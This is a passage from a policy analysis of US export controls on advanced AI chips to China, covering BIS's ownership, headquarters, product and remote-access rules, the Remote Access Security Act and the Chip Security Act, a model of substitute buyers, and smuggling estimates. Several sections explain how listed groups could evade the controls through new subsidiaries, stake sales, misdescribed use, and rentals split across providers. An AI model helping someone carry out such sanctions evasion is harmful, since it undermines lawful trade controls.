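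Stockpiling is a simpler decision. Until January, an unlisted subsidiary can lawfully buy as many unrestricted servers and switches for its own use as it can afford. If the rule returns, the subsidiary can keep using them but will need licences for new American spare parts. Buying makes sense even if the parent thinks the rule is unlikely to return, because the subsidiary would probably have needed the equipment eventually.

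No published study shows how many groups have done any of this, but Wingtech's history is suggestive. In July 2025, two months before the Affiliates Rule existed, Caixin described the company as "forced" by the Entity List to sell its contract manufacturing business. Karremans accused Zhang of transferring assets to another company. If that company belonged to Zhang and not to Wingtech, the transfers would also have put the assets beyond the rule's reach, because BIS has apparently not listed Zhang personally. Avoiding the rule need not have been the motive. Kharon and WireScreen could find out whether such sales are common by repeating their 2025 searches for listed parties' subsidiaries and comparing the old and new stakes.

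Nexperia cannot use the notice in the same way, because Wingtech can hardly sell a stake in it while a court-appointed administrator holds the shares and the two companies are suing each other. If BIS restores the rule unchanged, Nexperia will come under it again. The temporary general licence that provided a grace period expired in 2025, so suppliers will need licences for Nexperia from the first day unless BIS issues a new general licence or grants an exclusion.

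## Rules based on headquarters, product and use

The Affiliates Rule applies only if a listed party owns enough of the buyer, but most of BIS's controls on AI chips do not depend on a listed owner. They can restrict a sale because of where the buyer's group is headquartered, what the chip can do, what the buyer will use it for, or who will use it over the internet. The truce with China did not suspend any of these controls.

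### Four tests and how a buyer could escape them

The headquarters test covers any company that has its head office, or whose ultimate parent has its head office, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, listed in the EAR as Country Group D:5, include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. If a Chinese group sold 11 percent of a subsidiary to escape the Affiliates Rule, the headquarters test would still cover the subsidiary as long as the group remained its ultimate parent. To escape this test too, the group would have to sell the business to owners elsewhere or move its own head office, and both are expensive. It could also hide its ownership. An exporter who trusted Megaspeed's entry in the Singapore register, for example, would have found no Chinese parent.

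The product test depends on the chip's performance, and BIS's main measure of that is total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The B200, one of the Blackwell chips, has a TPP of about 36,000.

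Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case whether to license chip sales to China if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is within both limits, and the B200 exceeds both. A buyer cannot get around these limits by changing its owners. It has to accept a weaker chip, find a maker outside US jurisdiction, or hope that Nvidia designs a chip just below the limits, as it has before.

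The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered groups that want to buy these chips for use in other countries. A Shanghai company may therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for use in Shanghai than for use in Kuala Lumpur.

A use test restricts a product based on the work it will do. A company can legitimately avoid the restriction by doing different work, but it can also evade the restriction simply by misdescribing the work. This is easy with AI chips because the same server can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day.

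The remote-user test applies to whoever uses the server remotely. A Chinese company that rents a server in Malaysia owns neither the server nor the building, so it could not evade the test by rearranging its shareholdings. It would have to get another company to sign the rental contract and pass on the computing power. This is again substitution, except that the replacement company rents rather than buys.

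### The guidance of May 2026

BIS first applied the headquarters test to advanced chips in November 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing system. That May, BIS said it would not enforce the new system, which gave exporters reason to wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

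BIS took a year to settle the question. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply the chips to a Chinese-headquartered group's subsidiary anywhere outside the United States. In June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that this also applied to servers containing the chips.

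By then Chinese AI companies had bought a great deal of hardware through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* cites a South China Morning Post source who thought the number of servers was probably in the hundreds of thousands. One anonymous source is weak evidence for such a large figure, but the practice seems to have been common.

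Tom's Hardware describes the guidance as closing a loophole, which implies that these purchases were legal when the companies made them. BIS says the requirement had applied all along, so a supplier who had sold without a licence had broken the rules. It still allowed "bona fide" data centre operators to keep using and servicing their chips until further notice.

Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. The law firm also asks whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, a problem that dates from 2023. Suppose a Chinese group and a German manufacturer each own half of a data-centre company in Poland. If both are ultimate parents, an exporter needs a licence to send the company advanced chips. If only one can be, somebody has to decide which, and BIS's guidance gives no percentage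 that would help.

Exporters also have to trace owners under the headquarters test. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises them to investigate a customer's ultimate beneficial owners, which is the same research that the Affiliates Rule requires and meets the same obstacles. Under the headquarters test, however, a Chinese parent is enough to trigger the license requirement even if it is not on a blacklist.

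### Why renting was legal

Under the guidance, Chinese companies could still easily rent servers from owners without a Chinese parent. A Malaysian family, for example, could buy Blackwell servers for its own data centre and rent all of them to a company in Beijing, because BIS did not regard the rental as an export.

BIS had taken that position in a January 2009 advisory opinion, when cloud computing was a small business, and repeated it in 2014, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The EAR cover goods, software and technology, but a customer who rents computing power receives the results of calculations, while the machine stays where it is. Data-centre companies in Southeast Asia relied on this reading to build much of their business with Chinese customers.

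### What the November 2026 rule requires of data centres

BIS issued the new rule on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, which means it takes effect immediately but is open to public comment until January 19, 2027. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order.

BIS attached the new condition to the chips instead of declaring that renting is an export. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Indirect access counts too, so the supplier still needs a licence if a Chinese user gets the computing power through a middleman.

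"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is roughly 760 H200s or 330 B200s. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up, rented around seven times that much computing power in Jakarta, so a supplier would now need a licence for that deal.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and copy data between them as one system. A provider therefore can't stay below the limit by putting half of a Chinese customer's chips in a second connected building. The customer could still rent 300 B200s from each of several unconnected providers. That would be inconvenient for training one large model, which needs fast links between the chips, but would suit a company that wants to run a finished model for millions of users.

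The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. If a data centre bought its servers to serve Malaysian banks and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, the change of use needs a licence, even if the current operator had no part in the original purchase. Building the chips into a foreign-made server with little other American content does not avoid the rule, because the usual 25 percent threshold does not apply.

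Providers that had such customers before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. If they keep serving these customers without one, they "face future export restrictions". Officials will judge applications case by case, so some of this business may continue.

BIS claims strict liability under the Affiliates Rule, but a supplier is liable under the data-centre provision only if it knew about the prohibited use. The duty to check customers makes it harder for a supplier to claim ignorance. If it never asked whom a data centre served, BIS could argue that it had deliberately avoided finding out.

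BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media user, because it did not think they posed the same threat. The exemption makes sense for online shops, but it could be the easiest part of the rule to abuse. ByteDance needs recommender systems and also develops large AI models. A data centre that rents whole servers to ByteDance may have no reliable way to tell which of the two the servers are running.

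### Licences for five more countries

The second part of the rule depends mainly on the destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese owner or customer. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so a data-centre company that moves to a sixth country may avoid the requirement only briefly.

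Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this country requirement if they report monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A Texas cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a country licence. However, it needs a licence if it will rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers there, because the exemption does not cover the data-centre provision.

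The exemption depends on who receives the chips, so it does little to help Aivres. When Aivres sells a server to an Indonesian telecoms company, the recipient is Indonesian and the sale needs a licence, regardless of Inspur's stake in Aivres. The November rule covers sales like this, which the Affiliates Rule would have missed even with a far lower ownership threshold.

BIS also tightened the rules for chip factories. It already presumed that certain advanced chips were meant for AI data centres unless the factory could show otherwise. The factory now has fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in a country to which exporting such chips requires a licence. Without this change, a Chinese company that could no longer buy or rent Nvidia's chips might have set up a design firm in Malaysia and ordered its own chips from a factory in Taiwan.

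### One group under both approaches

Lanting, an invented AI company in Hangzhou, is on the Entity List and owns 33 percent of Selat, a computing company in Malaysia. A Malaysian family owns the other 67 percent. Pelangi, an independent data-centre company with Malaysian owners and sites in Malaysia and Japan, rents servers to Lanting. In this example, the Affiliates Rule is back in force, and "ordinary switches" are a model that other Chinese buyers can get without a licence.

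| Transaction | Entity List and Affiliates Rule | Headquarters, product, country and use rules |
|---|---|---|
| Lanting buys ordinary switches for Hangzhou | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Lanting buys Blackwell servers for Hangzhou | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Selat buys ordinary switches for Malaysia | No licence needed, but the exporter must make inquiries | No licence needed |
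| Selat buys Blackwell servers for its own use in Malaysia | No licence needed, but the exporter must make inquiries | Licence needed because of the country |
| Selat buys Blackwell servers for its own use in Japan | No licence needed, but the exporter must make inquiries | Licence needed only if its ultimate parent is Chinese |
| Pelangi buys 1,000 B200s for Malaysia to rent to Lanting | Not covered | Licence needed because of the country and the use |
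| Pelangi buys 1,000 B200s for Japan to rent to Lanting | Not covered | Licence needed because of the use |
| Pelangi rents Lanting 1,000 B200s it already has in Japan | Not covered | Licence needed because the use has changed |
| Pelangi buys 150 B200s for Japan to rent to Lanting, its only Chinese customer | Not covered | No licence needed |

The Affiliates Rule does not change any of these results. Exports to Lanting need licences because it is listed by name, Lanting owns less than 50 percent of Selat, and Pelangi has no listed owner. If Lanting raised its stake in Selat to 50 percent, the rule would apply and an exporter would need a licence to send Selat even the switches.

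If BIS had never listed Lanting, the middle column would contain no licence requirements, while the right-hand column would stay the same. The great advantage of the newer rules is that they can cover a project even when BIS has not yet noticed the company behind it. Their disadvantage is that they do not cover ordinary goods. A listed group can build a useful data centre from unrestricted processors, switches and software, and only a listing or an ownership rule stops a supplier from selling these to the group's subsidiaries.

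Selat's purchase for Japan is the hard case because a one-third owner is not obviously a parent, especially when one family owns the rest. If the family does whatever Lanting wants, officials might treat Lanting as the parent, but the exporter would have little evidence of this. Lanting could also have Selat rent the 1,000 chips from Pelangi in Japan. The supplier would not need a licence if Selat used the chips itself and had no Chinese parent. It would need one if it knew that Selat was letting Lanting's engineers log in. The law is clear in both cases, but the contract and the share register could be the same in each.

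### Nvidia stops shipments

A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) adds that Dell and Supermicro told buyers Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Nvidia declined to comment, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

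The halt may hold up buyers who have never had a Chinese customer. They would need a licence anyway unless they belonged to an American group, so Nvidia gains little by letting their orders through before it has worked out how to comply. Nvidia also has a lot of business at stake. Its Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion in revenue in 2025, up 72 percent in a year, though that includes some sales to Taiwan and China.

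The rule has also already disrupted finance. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance. Two people told the Financial Times that some bankers who had agreed to fund the project had stopped issuing about $500 million in credit. If their account is right, the rule put the project in doubt before BIS had refused anyone a licence. Neither Aolani nor ByteDance responded to the newspaper.

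These are early signs of pressure on Chinese companies' access to chips, but they are weak evidence of whether the pressure will last. A freeze of a few weeks might only delay projects. Better evidence will come after February 17, when existing providers will need licences to keep serving large Chinese customers.

### Objections from industry and abroad

Industry's most immediate complaint is that nobody knows how to comply. An executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" and that the 90-day period had already begun. The objection is reasonable, because a data centre in Malaysia may never have applied for an American export licence, and its customers' contracts may run for years.

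Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. The firm also calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable". Providers could rely on BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014. BIS can change its policy for the future, but it would have a weaker case if it penalised a company for a rental that those opinions allowed.

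The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that no earlier BIS rule in the fellow's experience had come from outside BIS. Outside authorship might help explain why BIS had so little guidance ready for applicants.

The governments of the five countries have their own reasons to object. Demand from Chinese technology companies has driven much of the data-centre boom in Malaysia and Indonesia, where investors have spent billions of dollars. American cloud companies can now equip sites there more easily than local ones can. Washington has also threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion, and Entity List designations for foreign companies that take part in it.

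Singapore could add that it had already been helping. Its police joined Commerce Department agents for on-site checks of Megaspeed in 2025, according to a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The US would answer that Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of chips by the time anyone checked, and that a licence requirement lets officials check a buyer before it gets the chips.

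China objected more sharply to the November rule than it had to the May guidance. In June its commerce ministry urged the United States to "correct its erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). In November the ministry said the new rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to 蔺's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026).

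The charge of long-arm jurisdiction is partly fair, since the rule can require a Malaysian company to get American permission before it serves a Chinese company in Malaysia. China claimed similar authority in its own rare-earth controls, which weakens the complaint. The threat of countermeasures is more serious, because China could bring those controls back if the truce ends in January.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act

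Two bills in Congress would put parts of this policy into law. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and by March Latham & Watkins was advising companies on it in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its own rule in November.

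The bill still matters because BIS's rule controls rentals only when chips move or their use changes abroad. A data centre could argue in court that giving a new customer a password transfers nothing. Express authority over remote access would remove most of that argument and could also let BIS deal with data centres inside the United States. The EAR define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country, so the November rule does not seem to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia.

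The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, deals with smuggling. It would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location after export, and it would require sellers to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted. In mid-November, ABC News listed chip tracking among the proposals before the Senate.

Location checks could reveal that a server sold to Malaysia was running in Shanghai, regardless of the buyer's name or owners. They cannot replace the November rule, because they would not detect an engineer in Shanghai remotely using a server still in Malaysia. Smugglers would also try to disable or spoof the tracking, so its value would depend on how hard that was.

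Neither bill seems to have become law by early December 2026. Both lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless the two houses pass them first or attach them to another bill. The November rule stays in force either way, but a later administration could repeal it much as this one repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

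## How quickly a blocked project can change buyers

When BIS lists a company, the project that relied on it may lose its American suppliers for years, for a few weeks or not at all. How much access it loses depends mostly on the set-up time, which is how long the project goes without a buyer while it finds or creates another, and the listing lag, which is how long the new buyer can purchase before BIS lists it too. If the set-up time is three months and the listing lag is two years, the project can buy American goods in 24 months out of every 27.

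This applies to goods that other Chinese buyers can get without a licence, such as ordinary servers and switches. No Chinese company can buy advanced AI chips without a licence, so for those chips the important factor is how long officials take to catch a smuggler.

### The company and the project

BIS lists a company, but it usually wants to hold back a project, meaning the people, money, computing power and plans inside that company. When about 200 of Sugon's employees went to Nettrix, for example, they took much of the project's know-how to a company that Sugon's listing did not cover.

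Money and code are the fastest parts of a project to move. A project can copy its software to another company's computers in an afternoon, and a parent can fund a new company almost as soon as it exists. Kharon found that Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers of language models, founded a wholly owned subsidiary about five weeks after BIS listed Zhipu. The subsidiary had 450 million yuan ($63 million) in paid-in capital and shared leaders with its parent. Kharon does not report that the subsidiary bought any American goods, so the case shows only how quickly a well-funded substitute can appear.

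Staff and customer contracts take a little longer to transfer, because each employee and customer has to agree. A large data centre cannot move. A new company can take over the lease, but if the listed company keeps using the machines, an American supplier who knows this still needs a licence to send spare parts. The project may also lose the manufacturer's technicians and software updates, which a reseller who bought the servers under a false name would struggle to request.

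Suppliers' trust is probably the slowest thing to rebuild. In July 2021 BIS listed Beijing E-Science, a supplier of laboratory equipment. Kharon found that Beijing E-Science's chairman, Minxian Kong, founded a company called Microblox at the same address seven days after the listing. Kong wholly owns Microblox, and BIS has not listed him, so the Affiliates Rule would not have covered it. A German firm announced a distribution agreement with Microblox in August 2024, about three years after its founding, though the company may have had other Western partners earlier.

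### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how these times interact. A substitute buys at a steady monthly rate from the end of its set-up time until BIS lists it. It is worth creating if

monthly gain × listing lag > cost of setting it up.

Suppose a blocked project wants to buy $10 million of American servers and switches a month. All the figures here are invented. Using this equipment instead of the best Chinese equipment is worth an extra $2 million a month to the project. A new subsidiary takes three months and $3 million to set up. A company owned by a former manager takes six months and $8 million, because the manager wants a share of the profits and the project needs a way to keep the manager loyal.

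With a listing lag of 24 months, the subsidiary buys $240 million of equipment before BIS lists it. The project gains $48 million, or $45 million after the cost of setting up the subsidiary. That averages $1.67 million a month over the full 27 months, including setup. The table repeats the calculation for the former manager's company and for a shorter lag. It assumes that the project starts preparing its next buyer only when BIS lists the current one.

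| Substitute | Listing lag | Share of months in which the project can buy | Average net gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subsidiary, no ownership rule | 24 months | 89 percent | $1.67 million |
| Former manager's company | 24 months | 80 percent | $1.33 million |
| New subsidiary, no ownership rule | 6 months | 67 percent | $1.00 million |
| Former manager's company | 6 months | 50 percent | $0.33 million |
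| New subsidiary, Affiliates Rule in force | None | 0 percent | None, so not worth creating |

The Affiliates Rule removes the listing lag for majority-owned foreign buyers but not for other buyers, so the project switches to the former manager's company. If BIS takes 24 months to list that company, the rule reduces the project's average gain by a fifth, from $1.67 million to $1.33 million a month. If BIS takes six months, it reduces the gain by two-thirds, from $1.00 million to $0.33 million. An ownership rule is therefore much more effective when BIS also lists other substitutes quickly. If BIS took less than four months, the former manager's company would not earn back its cost, and the project would do better to buy Chinese equipment.

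A careful project would prepare its next buyer before the current one was listed. If it always had a spare company ready, it would never lose access after the first switch, and with a six-month lag it would gain about $0.67 million a month instead of $0.33 million. The model also doesn't account for servers that the substitute has already bought, which keep running after a listing. Even a company that BIS eventually lists may therefore have served most of its purpose.

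Aivres's traced exports totaled $5.6 billion over 23 months, or about $240 million a month. Nobody has shown that Aivres was buying for a blocked project, but if a substitute traded at that rate, each extra month of listing lag would let through 24 times as much equipment as in the example.

### How long BIS has taken

Public records show the time between a company's listing and the listing of its affiliates or successors. This differs slightly from the listing lag, because an affiliate or successor may have started buying for the project only after the first company was listed, or may never have bought for it.

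| Listed company | Related company | When it was founded | When BIS listed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 38 affiliates | Various dates | 15 months after Huawei |
| Inspur Group | Six subsidiaries | The main one existed already | Nearly 25 months after Inspur Group |
| Sugon | Nettrix | 6 months after Sugon's listing | 69 months after Sugon |
| Biren, a chip designer | Two new subsidiaries | Around the time of Biren's listing | Still unlisted after a year and a half |
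| Beijing E-Science | Microblox | 7 days after E-Science's listing | Still unlisted more than four years later |

BIS can act much faster, as when it added 46 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List three months after their parent. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) hand-collected the listings of Chinese companies for *Securing Technological Leadership?* and noticed that BIS often adds further subsidiaries a few months after the first. Nettrix and Microblox, the two companies in the table with no known majority owner on the Entity List, both had long lags. The Affiliates Rule would not cover such substitutes, so BIS would still have to list them individually.

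Five cases are too few for an average, and the sample is probably biased in both directions. Journalists and data vendors write about striking cases, so they tend to leave out substitutes that were listed quickly. Substitutes that nobody ever notices are also left out, so the longest lags are missing too.

Some substitute buyers already exist, so they take no time to set up. According to The Wire China, Huawei had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries outside the Entity List's restrictions in summer 2025, six years after its own listing. Many of them may have had no use for American equipment, but Huawei did not need to register a new company to order through one of them.

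Changing a company's owner can be just as quick. Graham Avery is a British businessman whom BIS listed in 2020 over an alleged scheme to obtain helicopters for Iran's military, which he has denied knowing about. On October 1, 2025, two days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, he gave up his full ownership of an estate management firm. Kharon found from company records that the new owners were a close associate and a woman whom social media posts identify as his daughter. The timing may be a coincidence, since an estate management firm has little need for American export licences, but the case shows that a share transfer need not take the three months assumed in some restructuring plans.

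### How many companies BIS can list

BIS's past output gives a rough idea of what its staff can manage. From 2018 to 2024, it added to the Entity List once every 35 days on average, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026). *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reports that BIS has added an average of 140 Chinese firms a year since 2018, with 308 in 2024.

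Naming each of the roughly 20,000 Chinese companies that listed parties are estimated to own would take BIS about 65 years at its 2024 pace and more than 140 at its average pace. No realistic increase in staff would let it catch up. This is the best practical argument for an automatic rule, which would let BIS's analysts spend their time on companies such as Nettrix, whose links to a listed party are harder to find.

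BIS may not get even a modest budget increase. Members of both parties and companies in the industry have objected to proposed cuts in its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. BIS is also doing less to help exporters spot substitute buyers on their own. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that fines are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Higher fines make suppliers more careful about new customers, but without guidance they may turn away honest ones too.

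But staffing cannot explain why the additions stopped altogether. Koren and Spicher found that BIS added no one to the list between October 2025 and June 26, 2026, the longest gap since 2008, which they connect to the truce with China. Every substitute buyer already in business had at least eight more months off the list. At $10 million a month, that is another $80 million worth of equipment for the project in the example.

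BIS also does not always act on what it knows. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former Commerce officials describe "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Secretary Lutnick and allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. They may have grievances, but their account fits the long delay before BIS listed Megaspeed. More analysts might not have shortened that delay.

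### What a listing does to the listed company

The largest study of how a listing affects companies suggests that it does them a great deal of harm, which would be unlikely if changing buyers were quick and cheap. Albertson and colleagues, economists at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, compared 149 listed Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. On average, a listing cut a company's revenue by 58 percent, its workforce by 33 percent and its total assets by 36 percent. The losses grew with time, with revenue down 35 percent after one year and 82 percent after five, although only companies listed before 2020 had five years of data. The study found no significant effect on profits or on the companies' ability to pay their debts.

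These are very large effects for a restriction on what a company can buy. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the companies' products got worse without American parts, that customers saw them as risky, or that the companies could not fill their orders. They also conclude that listed firms have few ways around the controls.

That last conclusion goes further than the data allow. As the study acknowledges, its data don't show whether listed companies respond by creating new, related ones. If 200 employees and their customers leave a listed company for an unlisted successor, the listed company's revenue and workforce both fall, and this counts as harm in the study even if the project carries on as before. BIS had listed 1,227 companies with addresses in China, but only about one in eight had enough data. Each had to report for at least three years after its listing, so the sample also leaves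 out companies that closed quickly. This makes the finding about debts less reassuring than it looks.

A study of projects would have to follow people and machines. Researchers could, for instance, track inventors who appear together on a listed company's patents and see which company they file for next, as The Wire China did for a few companies. They could then add the successor's revenue to the listed company's. If the total fell by much less than 58 percent, much of the measured loss was business that had moved to the successor.

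Crosignani and colleagues studied the suppliers' side of the trade, using records of which companies supply which. After BIS put one of their customers on a blacklist, American suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than comparable exporters did, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones with Chinese customers. The suppliers seem to have feared that other customers would pass goods on to the listed one, or would be listed next.

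This is the best evidence that substitution is harder than registering a company. It also suggests the purchasing rate in the model is too high. If suppliers' caution cut it by 60 percent, the project's gain would fall from $2 million to $0.8 million a month, and the former manager's company would need ten months to earn back its cost instead of four. But the study counts relationships, not the value of goods, and many of those relationships come from public filings. A shell company that buys a few servers from a distributor would probably never appear in it.

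Crosignani and colleagues also found that listed companies replaced the American suppliers they lost with new Chinese ones, so their number of suppliers hardly changed. Revenue rose at foreign firms that already supplied them. The study's example is ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, whose sales to listed Chinese firms grew until the Netherlands restricted them several years later. A project can therefore get around a listing by changing its seller while keeping the same buyer. The new suppliers may well make inferior products, though, which a count of suppliers would not show.

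### Research after a listing

The evidence on how listings affect research is more divided. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), matched listed Chinese firms with unlisted ones that had similar patent records. A listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9 percent, or by 14.0 percent after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States.

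If that is right, these firms mainly lost contact with American colleagues, which a front company in Hong Kong cannot get for them. However, the patent data stop in 2019, before BIS listed most of the Chinese companies now on the list. The paper, like the MITRE study, tracks companies, so it would miss patents that the same inventors filed through an unlisted successor.

Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024) used similar methods and found the opposite, that listings stimulated innovation in the blacklisted firms and across their industries. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending in data from 2015 to 2022. The results may conflict partly because innovation is a poor measure of what a project has lost. A company that designs its own version of an American part may file more patents and still end up with a worse part than the American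 one.

Sanctions on Russia provide a longer record, but they also show that government support can make the effects of sanctions harder to see. Albertson and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Nigmatulina in which sanctioned firms imported less but increased their revenue and capital. They also describe other work that points to subsidies, state contracts and loans as the reason. A Chinese project with generous support from a city government might likewise grow after a listing, even if it bought fewer American goods.

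Trade statistics are better at showing that goods have taken a new route. After Western governments restricted exports to Russia in 2022, Western exports to Russia's neighbours, such as Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, rose sharply. Such figures can show that a country is importing far more than it needs. They don't identify the final buyer, so even a perfect count of rerouted goods would not show how long any particular project waited for them.

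### How many chips reach China anyway

*Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved advanced AI chips into China with computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The estimate's 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

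Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first method added up the chips that went missing or went to China according to indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, assuming that known cases were most likely about a quarter of the total. This gave a middle estimate of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each seemed to sell, which gave a middle estimate of 700,000.

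The weakest part of the estimate is the assumed share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. That share could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Two cases, the Supermicro prosecution and Megaspeed's apparently missing chips, also make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. No court has settled the Supermicro case, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

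Other estimates are similar but provide little independent support. The think tank CNAS estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated about 450,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. The underlying market evidence is weak. CNAS (2025) found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

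Even the low end of Epoch AI's range would cost about $5 billion at the prices in the Supermicro case, several hundred times the value of the shipments C4ADS traced. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips the documents mentioned explicitly.

Smuggling can also be fast. According to Epoch AI's account of the Supermicro indictment, $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, or about $255 million a month. Small front companies may last only a few months. Prosecutors alleged that two men used a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, to send 400 older Nvidia chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Fortune reports that law enforcement stopped two further attempts.

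These estimates cover only hardware that entered China, so they leave out the servers that Chinese companies rented abroad. They also don't show which projects got the chips, so a listed military laboratory might have received many of them or almost none. The estimates are good evidence that a ban has not kept advanced chips out of China, but weaker evidence of how long a listed project has to wait for them.

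### Whether delay is enough

Supporters of export controls can accept most of this. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the controls as a way to "impose costs on adversaries" (quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025). On this view, a listing works if it makes a project slower and more expensive, even if the project eventually obtains the restricted items.

Epoch AI puts the resale price of smuggled servers at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, a project that spends $10 million a month gets equipment that would normally cost between $5 million and $6.7 million, and it may get no warranty or technical support. Delay matters more in AI than in most industries, because a server that arrives a year late may already be much slower than newer ones.

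Critics answer that the delay gives China time to stop needing American products. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that the controls pushed Chinese firms towards domestic suppliers and benefited Huawei most, giving it more customers to pay for its research. The new Chinese suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues found are consistent with this, although China was trying to build its own chip industry long before BIS listed Huawei.

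The delay also hurts American companies. The same study estimates that suppliers lost $130 billion in market value after BIS blacklisted their customers. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* notes that these are the firms whose technological lead the controls are supposed to protect.

The losses suggest that substitution does not completely defeat the controls. If a listed company could buy the same goods through another company, its suppliers would keep most of their sales. Investors evidently expected a large drop in sales, though some of the losses may reflect fear of wider restrictions or Chinese retaliation.

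Both sides may be right about different goods. A listing hurts a project only as long as American equipment is better than what the project can buy elsewhere. Chinese firms make good ordinary switches, so the American advantage in those may already be small, and a long delay gains the United States little. The advantage is still large for the best AI chips, so a delay of even a few months could be valuable, but a listing adds little because the China-wide controls already cover those chips.
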